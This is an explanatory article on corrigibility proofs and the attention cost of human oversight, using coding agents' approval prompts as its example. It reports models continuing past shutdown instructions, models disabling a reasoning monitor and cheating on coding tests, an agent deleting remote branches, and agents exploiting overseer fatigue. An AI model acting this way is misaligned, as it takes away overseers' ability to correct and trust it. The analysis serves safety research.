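# The attention cost of human oversight and its effect on corrigibility arguments

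## Corrigibility, human oversight and what attention costs

Corrigibility is an AI system's disposition to let its overseers correct it, change it or shut it down, without resisting or manipulating them. An overseer is the person entitled to approve, stop or correct the system. AI safety researchers have made several mathematical arguments that a suitably designed system would accept correction. These arguments are mainly about the machine, but correction also takes a person's attention, which is limited.

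A coding agent shows the difficulty on a small scale. Anthropic's Claude Code is a program in which a language model edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. In its Manual mode, it shows an approval prompt before running most commands. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, the agent tries to run a project's test suite, and the prompt displays the command, `npm test`. The programmer can approve it once, approve it and future uses of the same command, approve it and let an automatic checker make later decisions, or refuse. Commands that only read, such as listing a directory, normally run without a prompt. If the programmer refuses, the surrounding software, rather than the model, blocks the command.

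Suppose the programmer has asked the agent to clean up old branches (parallel lines of work on the same code) and has since answered sixty prompts, nearly all harmless. The sixty-first command would delete branches from the shared copy that colleagues use. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists a similar internal incident, in which an agent deleted remote branches after misreading an instruction. In the hypothetical case, the agent has done everything one could ask to allow correction. It stopped, showed the real command, and would have accepted a no. But if the programmer presses yes out of habit, the branches are still deleted. An argument that the agent will accept correction may not help if the person has stopped reading the prompts.

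Many new users no longer see this prompt. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on several Anthropic plans have started in a mode where a classifier, a second model that sorts actions into safe and risky, reviews them instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

### What corrigibility asks of the system

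The usual starting point is a list by Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*. They call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction, including at least these:

1. It puts up with its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and preferably helps.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, when they break, or at least reports the breakage.
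4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds other systems. Any new agent it creates must be corrigible too.

Intelligence alone does not make an agent corrigible. An agent that maximises a utility function, a numerical measure of success, will usually score better if it keeps running and its utility function stays the same. By default, it therefore has a reason to resist being shut down or having that function changed. It still has this reason even if it knows that its programmers meant to give it a different goal.

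Soares and colleagues studied a simplified version of the problem with three steps: the agent acts, the programmers press a shutdown button or do not, and the agent acts again. The programmers can reward the agent for shutting down when they press the button, but the agent will use resources to prevent the press if the reward is too low, or to cause it if the reward is too high, perhaps by doing something alarming on purpose. A reward that matches what the agent could get by carrying on removes both incentives in the simplest case, though none of the paper's proposals met all of its requirements.

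In this model, the button press is an observation whose probability depends on the agent's earlier actions. The model doesn't include a person who has to notice that something is wrong or decide whether checking is worth the effort. This simplification is fair for studying the agent's incentives, but it leaves a gap in any argument that uses the result to show that a deployed system is safe.

### Approving, watching and holding the stop button

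An agent that needs prior approval defers to its overseer by proposing each action and waiting for a decision. The overseer doesn't have to spot trouble unaided, because the agent brings them each question, but they do have to make judgements repeatedly. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) explain in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the approver has to assess each decision as an expert in the task would, guard against unintended outcomes, follow a plan of many steps, and remember what the agent has already done. The approver is usually also the user, who has their own job to finish. Someone must also choose which actions need approval, and Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) point out in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that an agent may have trouble telling which of its actions are consequential.

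When a person oversees an agent by watching and interrupting, rather than approving actions in advance, the agent proceeds unless the person steps in. The person has to keep watching through long stretches in which nothing goes wrong, recognise trouble without a cue, and act before the damage is done. Claude Code users move towards this style as they gain experience. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure passes 40%. Interruptions also rise, from 5% of turns among new users to around 9% among experienced ones. Anthropic interprets this as a sign of active monitoring, which it may be, but the most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow,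 hanging or excessive (17%). Interruption counts also leave out the times when someone should have interrupted but didn't.

Holding a stop button takes the least attention from minute to minute. At the highest of the five levels of autonomy that Feng and colleagues define, the user can read activity logs but cannot redirect the agent, and has only an emergency switch that shuts everything off. They leave open what monitoring the user would need to know when to press it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that on some business platforms the only choice was to stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment, so an overseer with a mild doubt about one agent has good reason to let it run.

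The same index shows how common each arrangement was among 30 prominent agents at the end of 2025. Its counts are based on what developers documented, since the index did not test the products. Three command-line agents asked for approval before sensitive operations such as editing files or running commands, and four browser agents asked only at high-risk steps such as logins and payments. Five products offered a mode for watching critical actions live. The most commonly documented control was a way to pause or stop the agent, which twenty products had and which relies entirely on the person to notice when to use it. Four agents ran autonomously with no documented way to stop them.

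### What a request takes from the overseer

Attention cost is what a request for input takes from the overseer. It has four parts: interruption, evaluation, waiting, and the effect of one request on how well the overseer judges later ones.

Approval prompts interrupt overseers because they appear when the agent reaches a command, whether or not the overseer is free. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that a user who must approve every command cannot start a large task and walk away. Starting a proper check also takes effort. Mitchell and colleagues cite research that people do not easily switch, in the middle of a task, from quick, habitual thinking to the slow, deliberate thinking that such a check requires.

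Evaluation is the work of judging a request, and it is hard to tell from the prompt how much is needed. Even a command as simple-looking as `npm test` runs whatever script the project's configuration file lists under that name, and the agent may have edited that file ten minutes earlier. To know what they were approving, a programmer would have to open the file, but the software lets them approve the command with a single keypress.

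Oversight also delays the work. An agent that asks its overseer forty times in an afternoon and waits three minutes for each answer is idle for two hours. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes review of every command as the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or several run in parallel. When the overseer is also the user, the delay falls on the same person who is supposed to review without rushing.

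After many prompts that needed no action, people stop looking closely at what they approve, an effect called approval fatigue. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two guards for the same coding agent. The guard that refers more actions to the human has the worse outcome, because every referral uses up attention and nudges the reviewer towards rubber-stamping. On this account, it is safest to ask about less than everything. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) also warns that frequent or time-pressured requests can make review worse. The size of the effect has to be measured, but it need not be small. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, and that paid testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

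Fatigue needs separate treatment because it reduces the benefit of asking, by making the overseer's next answer less likely to be right. Interruption, evaluation and waiting take time, which one can estimate in minutes and subtract from that benefit. A needless question about a test suite does almost no harm at the time, but the damage shows up an hour later, when the agent has excellent grounds to ask and the overseer says yes by reflex. An agent that weighs each request in isolation will therefore ask too often, even if it counts every minute of the overseer's time correctly.

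### Catch rate, false-alarm rate and base rate

The number of needless questions a person faces depends on three quantities. The catch rate is the share of harmful actions that a detector flags or an overseer stops. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that they flag or block. The base rate is the share of reviewed actions that are harmful. A detector can be a person, a classifier, or a fixed rule about which commands need a prompt.

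Suppose 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, and a detector flags 95% of harmful actions and 5% of safe ones. Over 100,000 actions:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Safe | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,090 | 94,910 | 100,000 |

The detector sounds excellent, and under 2% of its flags are real. A person who works through them meets about 53 false alarms for every harmful action. In general, with base rate b, catch rate c and false-alarm rate f, the share of flags that are real is

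bc / (bc + (1 − b)f).

When b is small, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. Raising the catch rate to 100% leaves the share of flags that are real just below 2%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% instead raises it to about 16%. A rule that prompts for everything has a catch rate and a false-alarm rate of 100%, so the share of prompts that matter is the base rate, 1 in 1,000.

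That base rate is an assumption. For scale, Anthropic used a model to classify nearly a million actions by agents and judged 0.8% of them irreversible. That category includes emails to customers, most of which are presumably fine.

Fewer false alarms usually come at the price of more misses. The two-stage classifier that Anthropic built for Claude Code illustrates the trade. Its fast first stage flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. With a slower second stage to recheck the flags, the false-alarm rate fell to 0.4% and the miss rate rose to 17%. At the assumed base rate, the first stage alone would give a human reviewer some 8,585 flags per 100,000 actions, 93 of them real. Both stages together would give 483, with 83 real. Letting ten more harmful actions through spares the reviewer about 8,100 false alarms. (The miss rates rest on only 52 dangerous actions,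 so they are rough.)

Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on what the reviewer does with the flags. A reviewer who rejects every harmful action they see stops 93 with the first stage alone and 83 with both stages. But if the first stage's longer queue tires the reviewer and they reject only half, they stop 46 or 47. Using both stages is then safer, even though it misses more harmful actions, because the reviewer can still stop 83 with the shorter queue.

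### Willingness and timely correction

Saying that people can correct a system may mean that the system is willing to be corrected, so that it stops when told to and does nothing to prevent the instruction. It may also mean that someone will notice a problem and object in time. The corrigibility literature has mostly worked on willingness. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) gives a typical definition of the shutdown problem, in which the agent must shut down when someone requests it and must not try to prevent the request. Nothing in this definition ensures that someone will make the request.

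Experiments on shutdown tend to test only whether models are willing to be shut down, because the experimenters supply the shutdown themselves and nobody has to detect a problem first. Thorstad describes one by Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. Three leading models of 2025 carried on past that point between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply reduced the rate to 2% or less for two of them, but only to 72% for the third, Grok 4. Thorstad argues that this is weak evidence that models would resist shutdown when a catastrophe is at stake, and notes that clearer instructions removed the behaviour in a follow-up by another team.

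Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, formally separate obedience from vigilance. Obedience means that the system shuts down whenever the human asks. Vigilance means that the human asks whenever, on the information available, continuing is expected to be worse than stopping. Their guarantee that the user comes to no net harm requires both, and also requires that shutdown itself be safe, so a lapse in vigilance breaks the guarantee even if the system is obedient. They call the resulting property "a joint property of the agent and human" and acknowledge that it requires constant supervision, which may be impractical.

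Under their definition, the agent's own behaviour must ensure that the human stays vigilant. An agent that sends so many prompts that its overseer stops reading them fails this test, even if it has never lied or disobeyed. It is less clear whether such an agent fails under the list by Soares and colleagues. It tolerates correction and deceives nobody, but whether it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it depends on whether that ability requires only a working button or also a person attentive enough to use it.

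Vigilance also depends on what the human can see. If the prompt shows `npm test` and the harm is in a script the programmer couldn't inspect, the programmer may meet the vigilance condition and still approve a disastrous action. A programmer fails the condition by approving, without scrutiny, a plainly worded command to delete the remote branches.

The chance of stopping a harmful action is the chance that someone objects in time multiplied by the chance that the system then complies. A perfectly obedient system whose overseer objects to one harmful action in five stops 20% of them, while a system that ignores a tenth of all objections stops 72% if its overseer objects to four in five. In the well-known off-switch game, a robot can let a human decide whether to switch it off. The basic form of the game assumes that the human objects whenever objecting would help. It also makes the free-feedback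 assumption, which is that asking takes no time or attention.

Obedience remains important despite the multiplication. A system that ignores a tenth of objections may ignore the most important ones, and a system that resists correction has an incentive to manipulate the overseer's attention too. Feng and colleagues ask how a misaligned agent might exploit a disengaged user to get risky actions approved.

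## Corrigibility theorems that rely on a human who objects when needed

The best-known mathematical argument for corrigibility starts with a robot that wants to help a human but doesn't know exactly what the human wants. The robot has a reason to leave its off switch alone, because a human who reaches for the switch gives the robot information about its plans. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this argument as a small game and proves that it holds, provided that the human uses the switch well.

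### The off-switch game

The robot has an action in mind. The action is worth U to the human, on a scale where switching the robot off is worth 0, so a negative U means that the human would be better off without the action. The human knows U. The robot knows only how likely the various values are, but its payoff is also U, because its designers built it to maximise the human's utility. It moves first and can do one of three things:

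1. Act. The robot carries out the action without consulting the human, for instance by disabling the switch. The payoff is U.
2. Defer. The robot announces the action and waits. If the human lets it go ahead, the payoff is U. If the human presses the switch, the payoff is 0.
3. Switch itself off. The payoff is 0.

A rational human lets the action go ahead when U is at least 0 and presses the switch otherwise. Deferring therefore yields the larger of U and 0, written max(U, 0). The robot has to choose before it learns U, so it compares average values: E[U] for acting, 0 for switching off, and E[max(U, 0)] for deferring.

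The proof takes two lines. Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. The same must then hold on average, so

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0),

and deferring is never worse than the better of the two alternatives. The size of the advantage, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call Δ, is

Δ = min{ P(U > 0) · E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) · E[−U | U < 0] }.

The first term is the gain from deferring instead of switching off, because good actions still go ahead. The second is the gain from deferring instead of acting, because the human prevents harm. If the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to it being harmful, both terms are positive and deferring is strictly the best move.

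Suppose a coding agent wants to delete some old branches. It assigns a 0.9 probability to the deletion being worth 10, and a 0.1 probability to it being worth −40 because a colleague still needs the branches. Deleting them without asking has an expected value of 9 − 4 = 5. Deferring to a rational human has an expected value of 9, since the human allows the deletion if it is good and blocks it if it is bad. The difference of 4 is the expected harm that the human prevents.

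The result is closely related to a theorem in decision theory that free information never has negative expected value. The information is free here too, because an action the human approves yields U whether or not the robot asks first. Leaving the human's time out of the payoffs in this way is the simplest form of the free-feedback assumption.

The human's choice also has to depend on U. If the switch let the action through at random with a fixed probability p, deferring would be worth p · E[U]. This lies between the value of acting and the value of switching off, so it can't exceed the better of the two. A robot therefore gains nothing by deferring to a person who presses the switch without regard to what the robot is about to do.

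When the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution, the advantage of deferring grows with the spread of the distribution and shrinks as the mean moves away from zero. A robot that is certain of U gains nothing by consulting even a perfect human, and it prefers to bypass one who might make the wrong decision. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, uncertainty beyond what the evidence justified made the robot less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from, so designers can't fix this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. They also note that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. A robot with another source might disable the switch, consult that source, and decide for itself.

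### Humans who err at random

Real people press the wrong button. To allow for this, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues replace the rational human with a "noisily rational" one, who lets the action go ahead with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)).

This human is nearly perfect when β is close to 0 and chooses almost at random when β is very large. In between, they make most of their mistakes when little is at stake. With β = 10, the human in the branch example wrongly refuses the good deletion 27% of the time but allows the bad one only 2% of the time. Deferring is worth about 6.5, compared with 5 for acting. With β = 25, the value of deferring falls to about 4.7, so the robot does better by bypassing the human.

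For a normally distributed belief with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring is

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(C).

Here π′ is the slope of π, which measures how much more likely the human is to say yes as the action gets better, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the gain from deferring to a discerning human when the robot is unsure. The second is the loss from being overruled by someone whose decisions have nothing to do with U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch, because the car knows quite well what it should do and the toddler doesn't.

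The noisy-human model overstates how well a tired person oversees, because someone who approves requests out of habit does not become more careful when a request is dangerous. In the branch example, if such a person stops a share c of bad deletions and refuses a share f of good ones, deferring is worth 9(1 − f) − 4(1 − c), which beats acting when 4c is greater than 9f. If the overseer stops half of the bad deletions and refuses a tenth of the good ones, deferring is worth 6.1. If they stop only a fifth of the bad ones, it is worth 4.9, less than the 5 from acting, so the robot should act alone.

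If the overseer approves everything, deferring is worth exactly 5, the same as acting. The robot is then indifferent between keeping the switch and disabling it, and even a tiny penalty for asking would make it prefer to disable the switch.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that can learn from a human over many rounds. In each round the human orders an action, and the robot decides whether to carry it out. The robot knows the features of each action but has to infer from the orders how much the human cares about each feature. One kind of robot obeys every order. Another estimates the human's preferences and takes the action that scores best on that estimate.

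Milli and colleagues prove that the best possible robot always does at least as well as an obedient one, and that it obeys blindly if and only if the human is rational. If the human makes mistakes, the best robot sometimes disobeys, and in the long run it follows only the right orders. The worse the human's judgement, the more the robot eventually gains from disobedience, but it also learns more slowly, because bad orders are poor evidence of what the human wants.

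An overseer's careless answers can therefore do harm beyond the errors themselves, because they give this kind of robot grounds to overrule later objections. Overruling those objections is harmful when the robot's model of the human is wrong. Milli and colleagues found in simulations that a robot whose model lacks some feature the human cares about obeys less than it should, and can do worse than a robot that simply follows orders. For example, a coding agent with no notion of colleagues' unfinished work might treat an overseer's sensible refusal to let it delete their branches as a mistake. Unnecessary features in the model make the robot more obedient.

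For the time being, Milli and colleagues recommend erring on the side of obedience. They also propose a safeguard in which the robot obeys every order for an initial period, ten orders in their simulation, and checks whether its model can explain them. If the model often can't, the robot keeps obeying.

The human in this model can be wrong but gives an order in every round, so the model cannot represent an overseer who has stopped paying attention.

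### Shutdown instructability and the proof of benefit

In the off-switch game, the robot is willing to be stopped because the human is competent. Carey and Everitt instead require obedience and ask what else is needed to leave the human no worse off.

Their model has five steps. The agent makes a decision, the human either requests shutdown or doesn't, the agent makes a second decision, the system shuts down or carries on, and the human receives utility U. The human may behave in any way at all. Write o for what the human can observe before deciding, and U_off for the utility that the human would receive if the system shut down. An agent is shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

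- Obedience: P(shutdown | do(request)) = 1. The "do" means that we imagine someone making the request, whether or not the human would really have made it. The agent must shut down even then, along with any sub-agents it has created.
- Vigilance: whenever E[U | o] < E[U_off | o], the human requests shutdown. The agent's behaviour must ensure, with probability 1, that this holds.
- Caution: E[U_off] ≥ 0. On average, shutting the system down leaves the human no worse off than a neutral level of 0.

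Without the caution requirement, an agent could make itself so indispensable that shutting it down would be a disaster, and a vigilant human would then have no reason to ask for a shutdown.

The proof that these conditions guarantee no net harm on average, or E[U] ≥ 0, runs as follows:

1. Let A be the set of observations, among those that can actually occur, for which E[U | o] < E[U_off | o].
2. For every observation in A, the human requests shutdown. *This is the line that uses vigilance.*
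3. By obedience, the system then shuts down, so in these cases the human receives U_off.
4. For every observation outside A, E[U | o] is at least E[U_off | o], because otherwise the observation would be in A.
5. Averaging over all observations gives E[U] ≥ E[U_off].
6. By caution, E[U_off] ≥ 0, and so E[U] ≥ 0.

Without the second line, the third has no effect, and the loss can be as large as the harm the agent does. Carey and Everitt expect that existing methods will sometimes fail to ensure vigilance with probability 1.

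The vigilance condition requires the human to object whenever an objection is needed, but it allows any number of needless objections. As Carey and Everitt remark, someone who always requests shutdown satisfies it, whatever they know. Such a person has a catch rate and a false-alarm rate of 100%. They get the full guarantee without any attention, but the agent never does any work. Better information about the agent's plans allows a vigilant human to request shutdown less often. To keep the guarantee and still get useful work from the agent, the human has to tell good plans from bad ones, which takes attention.

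To avoid the need for constant supervision, Carey and Everitt consider an alternative they call shutdown alignment, in which the system shuts itself down whenever it should, whether or not anyone asks. The proof that the system benefits the human then doesn't require the human to be vigilant. However, the benefit now depends entirely on how well the system understands what the human values, and the human may lose control. In one of their examples, a chatbot manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what the user asks. It still counts as shutdown aligned because it has worked out what the user really wanted and shuts down when it should.

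An agent that has to ensure vigilance faces a similar problem, because it can't check exactly whether the human ought to object without knowing the human's true utility function. If the developers knew that function, they could have the system maximise it directly and would have much less need for instructions. Carey and Everitt suggest partial substitutes, such as AI advisers that debate a plan's merits, or training the agent to describe the consequences of its plans in detail. These may well help people object at the right time, but they also give the overseer more to read.

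### When the robot misreads the objection

Even a fully attentive human may be unable to correct a robot that misunderstands them. The off-switch game is a type of assistance game, in which a human and a robot work towards the same goal but only the human knows what it is. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a very simple assistance game in which the human can't get the robot to do the right thing.

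A human and a robot are building one of two shapes out of four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and the human places one more before the robot places the last. Shape A needs both remaining blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. The robot reads the human's move literally, assuming that the human picks at random among the moves that would be best for someone building alone.

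Someone who wants A has to place their block at the side. Someone who wants B can start with either block, so the robot expects them to choose the side half of the time. If the robot's initial probability for A is b, then by Bayes' rule a block at the side raises it to

b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b).

Suppose b is 1/4 and the human wants A. If the human puts the first block at the side, the robot's probability for A rises to 0.4, but it still thinks B is more likely and puts its own block on top, which completes B. If the human puts the first block on top instead, the robot becomes certain that the goal is B and puts its block at the side, which also completes B. The human has no move that leads to A. The same happens whenever b is below 1/3, meaning that the robot starts with a probability above 2/3 on the wrong goal. A more careful human wouldn't do better, because the calculation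 already assumes a human who makes no mistakes.

The remedy is a robot that treats the human's moves as signals. Suppose a human wants B and expects to work with a literal-minded, slightly erratic robot. The human should put a block on top, because that leaves the robot in no doubt about the goal, while a block at the side leaves some. A human who wants A still chooses the side. A robot that expects people to reason this way can take a block on top to mean B and a block at the side to mean A, so it knows the goal after one move, whatever it believed before.

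Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that a single round of such reasoning leads to the best possible teamwork in games where the signals are clear and sending them doesn't set back the task. The proof assumes that the human is perfectly rational and ignores the effort of working out which move sends the right signal. If the robot is strongly convinced of B at the start, the signalling move may be only slightly better than the other one. This advantage shrinks as the imagined literal robot becomes more decisive, and the human's precision then has to grow exponentially to compensate.

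People who don't think about signals can be worse off with the signal-reading robot. A user who wants B might put the first block at the side, since either move would do. With b at 1/4, the literal robot would then put its block on top and finish B correctly, but the signal-reading robot would conclude that the user wants A and build A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that reading moves as signals makes a robot more responsive to the human even if its model of the human is inaccurate, which gives the human more control over the outcome. This helps a user who knows that the robot is watching for signals, but if the user is just clicking through, the robot reads a lot into a move they barely thought about.

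### Willingness that does not depend on the human's judgement

Other researchers have tried to design systems that accept correction regardless of how well the human judges. Their arguments that such a system would be willing to accept correction mostly don't depend on the human, so their results don't cover whether anyone will press the button.

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) gives the agent five separate utilities. In order of priority, they reward it for deferring, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding actions that close off future options, and doing its task. Their weights are far enough apart that the safety utilities outrank task performance. The agent scores +1 on the first utility if it waits for approval and −1 if it acts without approval or switches itself off. This score does not depend on the human's answer. Nayebi can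 therefore prove that the agent will defer whenever deferring is possible, even to a human who often makes mistakes.

This guarantee covers only the agent's conduct. Nayebi also proves that corrigibility and benefit to the human are logically independent, so an agent can satisfy the corrigibility conditions and still do net harm. To show that the five utilities benefit the human, Nayebi assumes that the human is vigilant and shutdown is safe, then applies Carey and Everitt's proof.

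Another theorem puts an upper bound on the probability of failure when the agent has learned the utilities imperfectly. The agent fails if it acts without approval, switches itself off, lies or takes an irreversible step. The theorem doesn't count a mistaken approval by the overseer as a failure.

Nayebi's agent would also be demanding to supervise, since it asks about everything. The multi-round version includes a "control meter" that tracks the gradual loss of human oversight, but the meter rises according to how risky the designers consider each action. Sixty harmless requests in a row would hardly move it, even if they exhausted the person answering them.

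*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) describes a way to modify almost any goal so that the agent accepts changes to it, including shutdown. The agent can refuse any update without penalty, so it has no reason to spend effort on preventing updates in other ways. Its reward for each action is what the original goal would be expected to yield if the agent took that action and refused updates, plus a small bonus if it accepts them. The agent receives this reward as soon as it chooses an action, so it has no reason to care what happens to its goal afterwards. Its best policy is to choose the actions that are best under the original goal and accept every update that arrives through the proper channel. Hudson proves that the modification does not reduce performance until someone requests an update.

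Hudson also tried the idea on three language models by describing the modified goal in the prompt. The models had to write code that passed a set of tests, which was possible only by cheating. They were told that a monitor, another language model, would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When they were also told that they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time, compared with 1% with the modified goal. But with the modified goal they still cheated in 92% of cases, slightly more often than without it. The monitor caught nearly all of this cheating, but the arrangement would have achieved little with a reviewer who had stopped reading the models' reasoning.

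Hudson acknowledges that an agent may do significant damage before anyone can request an update. In addition, the transformation discourages actions that prevent updates only if those actions have some downside for the agent. Sending an overseer more messages than they can read might have no downside for it.

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes a different kind of preference. A trajectory is one possible life of the agent, ending in shutdown. Thornley's agent has preferences between many trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths. Having no preference means that the agent chooses between them at random, and keeps doing so even if one of them gets better. People can have preferences like this too. For example, someone might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with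 chocolate chips, yet always choose mint with chips over plain mint.

Thornley needs this incompleteness because an agent with complete preferences is neutral about shutdown only if a short and a long trajectory are exactly equally good, and the slightest improvement to either one makes the agent prefer it. Thornley proves that the proposed preferences, together with some further conditions, lead the agent to maximise expected utility while ignoring how likely each trajectory length is. The agent behaves as if it were certain that it couldn't affect when it will be shut down, so even one that cares only about paperclips would not give up a single paperclip to avoid shutdown.

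Developers can train such an agent by lowering its reward when it repeatedly chooses trajectories of the same length, while preventing it from remembering its earlier choices, so that it has to randomise. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) applied this method to reinforcement-learning agents and language models in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. According to Thorstad, the agents in small grid worlds learned to be almost perfectly neutral about length and to collect nearly as many coins as possible for each length they chose.

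Thorstad objects that this neutrality can make an agent perform much worse. In one example, an agent has two moves but can gain three more by pressing a button. An ordinary agent learns to press it and collects both coins on the board, while a neutral agent presses it only some of the time. The loss can be made arbitrarily large by adding coins that the agent can reach only with extra moves. Hudson adds that the proposal falls short of full corrigibility, because an agent with even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command acts as if its survival were certain.

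Thornley presents the proposal as a third line of defence, for use if developers fail both to give an agent the right goals and to make it reliably averse to resisting shutdown. The agent may well then be doing something harmful, and safety depends on a person noticing, which the agent has no reason to help with. It won't give up anything to hide from its overseer and stay on, and for the same reason it won't give up anything to warn the overseer so that they can switch it off.

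The results differ in what they assume about the human:

| Result | What it guarantees | What it assumes about the human |
|---|---|---|
| Off-switch game (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues) | Deferring is never worse for the robot than acting or switching off | Allows the action exactly when it is beneficial, at no cost |
| Off-switch game with a noisy human (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues) | Deferring is best if the robot is unsure enough and the human discerning enough | Errs at random, mostly when little is at stake |
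| Learning from orders (Milli and colleagues) | The best robot does at least as well as an obedient one, and always obeys only a rational human | Gives an order in every round |
| Shutdown instructability (Carey and Everitt) | No net harm to the human on average | Requests shutdown whenever continuing is expected to be worse |
| Reading actions as signals (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac) | The robot learns the goal from one action | Is rational and chooses actions for what they signal |
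| Ranked utilities (Nayebi) | The agent defers, tells the truth and preserves the switch | Nothing; vigilance for the added guarantee of benefit |
| Corrigibility transformation (Hudson) | The agent accepts updates and won't pay to prevent them | Nothing about when anyone requests an update |
| Incomplete preferences (Thornley) | The agent won't pay to change when it is shut down | Nothing about whether anyone shuts it down |

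## What a price on human input does to the theorems

In the off-switch game, a robot that is unsure whether its action is good does best to wait for a rational human's decision, because asking takes nothing from the human and the answer can only help. Now suppose that each request lowers the human's utility by c, measured on the same scale as the value of the action, to account for the interruption, the effort of judging and the delay. The human still always answers correctly.

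### When asking is worth the price

The robot now gets E[U] on average if it acts, 0 if it switches itself off, and E[max(U, 0)] − c if it defers. It should therefore defer only if

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0) ≥ c.

The left side is the value of asking. It can't be negative, so when c is 0 the robot can always defer without loss. When c is positive, the robot can do so only if the value of asking reaches a threshold.

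In the earlier coding agent example, asking was worth 4 because it guarded against a 10% chance of 40 units of harm, so the agent should ask at any price up to 4. If the agent thinks the chance is only 1%, asking is worth 0.4, and at a price of 0.5 it deletes the branches without asking.

When the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ (its spread), the value of asking is

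σ · φ(μ/σ) − |μ| · Φ(−|μ|/σ),

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of a point. Three cases show how it behaves:

| Mean | Spread | Believed chance of harm | Value of asking | Choice at a price of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 16% | 0.083 | Asks |
| 2 | 1 | 2.3% | 0.0085 | Acts alone |
| 2 | 4 | 31% | 0.79 | Asks |

Asking is worth most when the mean is 0, where it is worth about 0.4 times the spread. A robot whose spread is less than 2.5 times the price therefore never asks, whatever the mean. The robot also learns something about what the human wants from each answer, which tends to narrow the spread, so a robot that asks a lot at first may well stop. Even before the spread narrows, the robot can accept substantial risk by not asking. With a spread of 1 and a price of 0.05, it stops asking once the mean passes about 1.26, when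 it still sees a 10% chance that the action is harmful.

When the robot chooses not to ask, the human is better off being left alone, provided the robot's beliefs and the price c are both right. By the robot's own estimate, each action it takes without asking has an expected harm below c, but this limit applies to each action separately, not to the total. If c is 0.05, a thousand unasked actions with an expected harm of 0.04 each add up to an expected harm of 40. The robot would still be right not to ask, because a thousand questions would cost 50.

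### Confidence that is slightly wrong

In the off-switch game, if there is no penalty for asking the human, the robot can be badly wrong about the odds and still defer, as long as it isn't completely certain. If there is a penalty, its probabilities have to be roughly right for it to defer when it should.

Suppose an action gains 1 if it goes well and loses 500 if it goes badly, and the robot believes the probability of the bad outcome is 0.001. Asking a human who can tell the two cases apart would then prevent an expected loss of 0.001 × 500 = 0.5. If the price of asking is 1, the robot acts without asking. But if the true probability is 0.01, asking would have prevented an expected loss of 5, five times the price, and the robot loses about 4 on average each time it acts. If asking were free, the robot would ask despite its mistake, because it would still expect to prevent a loss of 0.5.

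A well-calibrated robot, whose probabilities match how often things actually happen, wouldn't have asked at this price either. It would have seen that acting loses 4 on average and that asking gains only 0.99 over doing nothing, just under the price, so it would have dropped the action. At a price of 0.6, the calibrated robot asks, for a net gain of 0.39, while the overconfident one still acts without asking.

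Experience corrects this kind of overconfidence slowly. If the true probability that an action goes badly is 0.01, there is a 37% chance that a hundred actions in a row go well. Such a run looks like good evidence that the robot can be trusted, and it does not correct the overconfidence.

The extreme case is a robot that doesn't represent its uncertainty at all. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) reports 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned a person's tastes from 30 noisy comparisons, then chose between acting, deferring and doing nothing. When the robot kept only a single best estimate of those tastes, as an ordinary neural network would, it never deferred, even though asking the person carried no penalty. When it kept track of its uncertainty, it sometimes deferred, and the exact method of calculating that uncertainty made fairly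 little difference.

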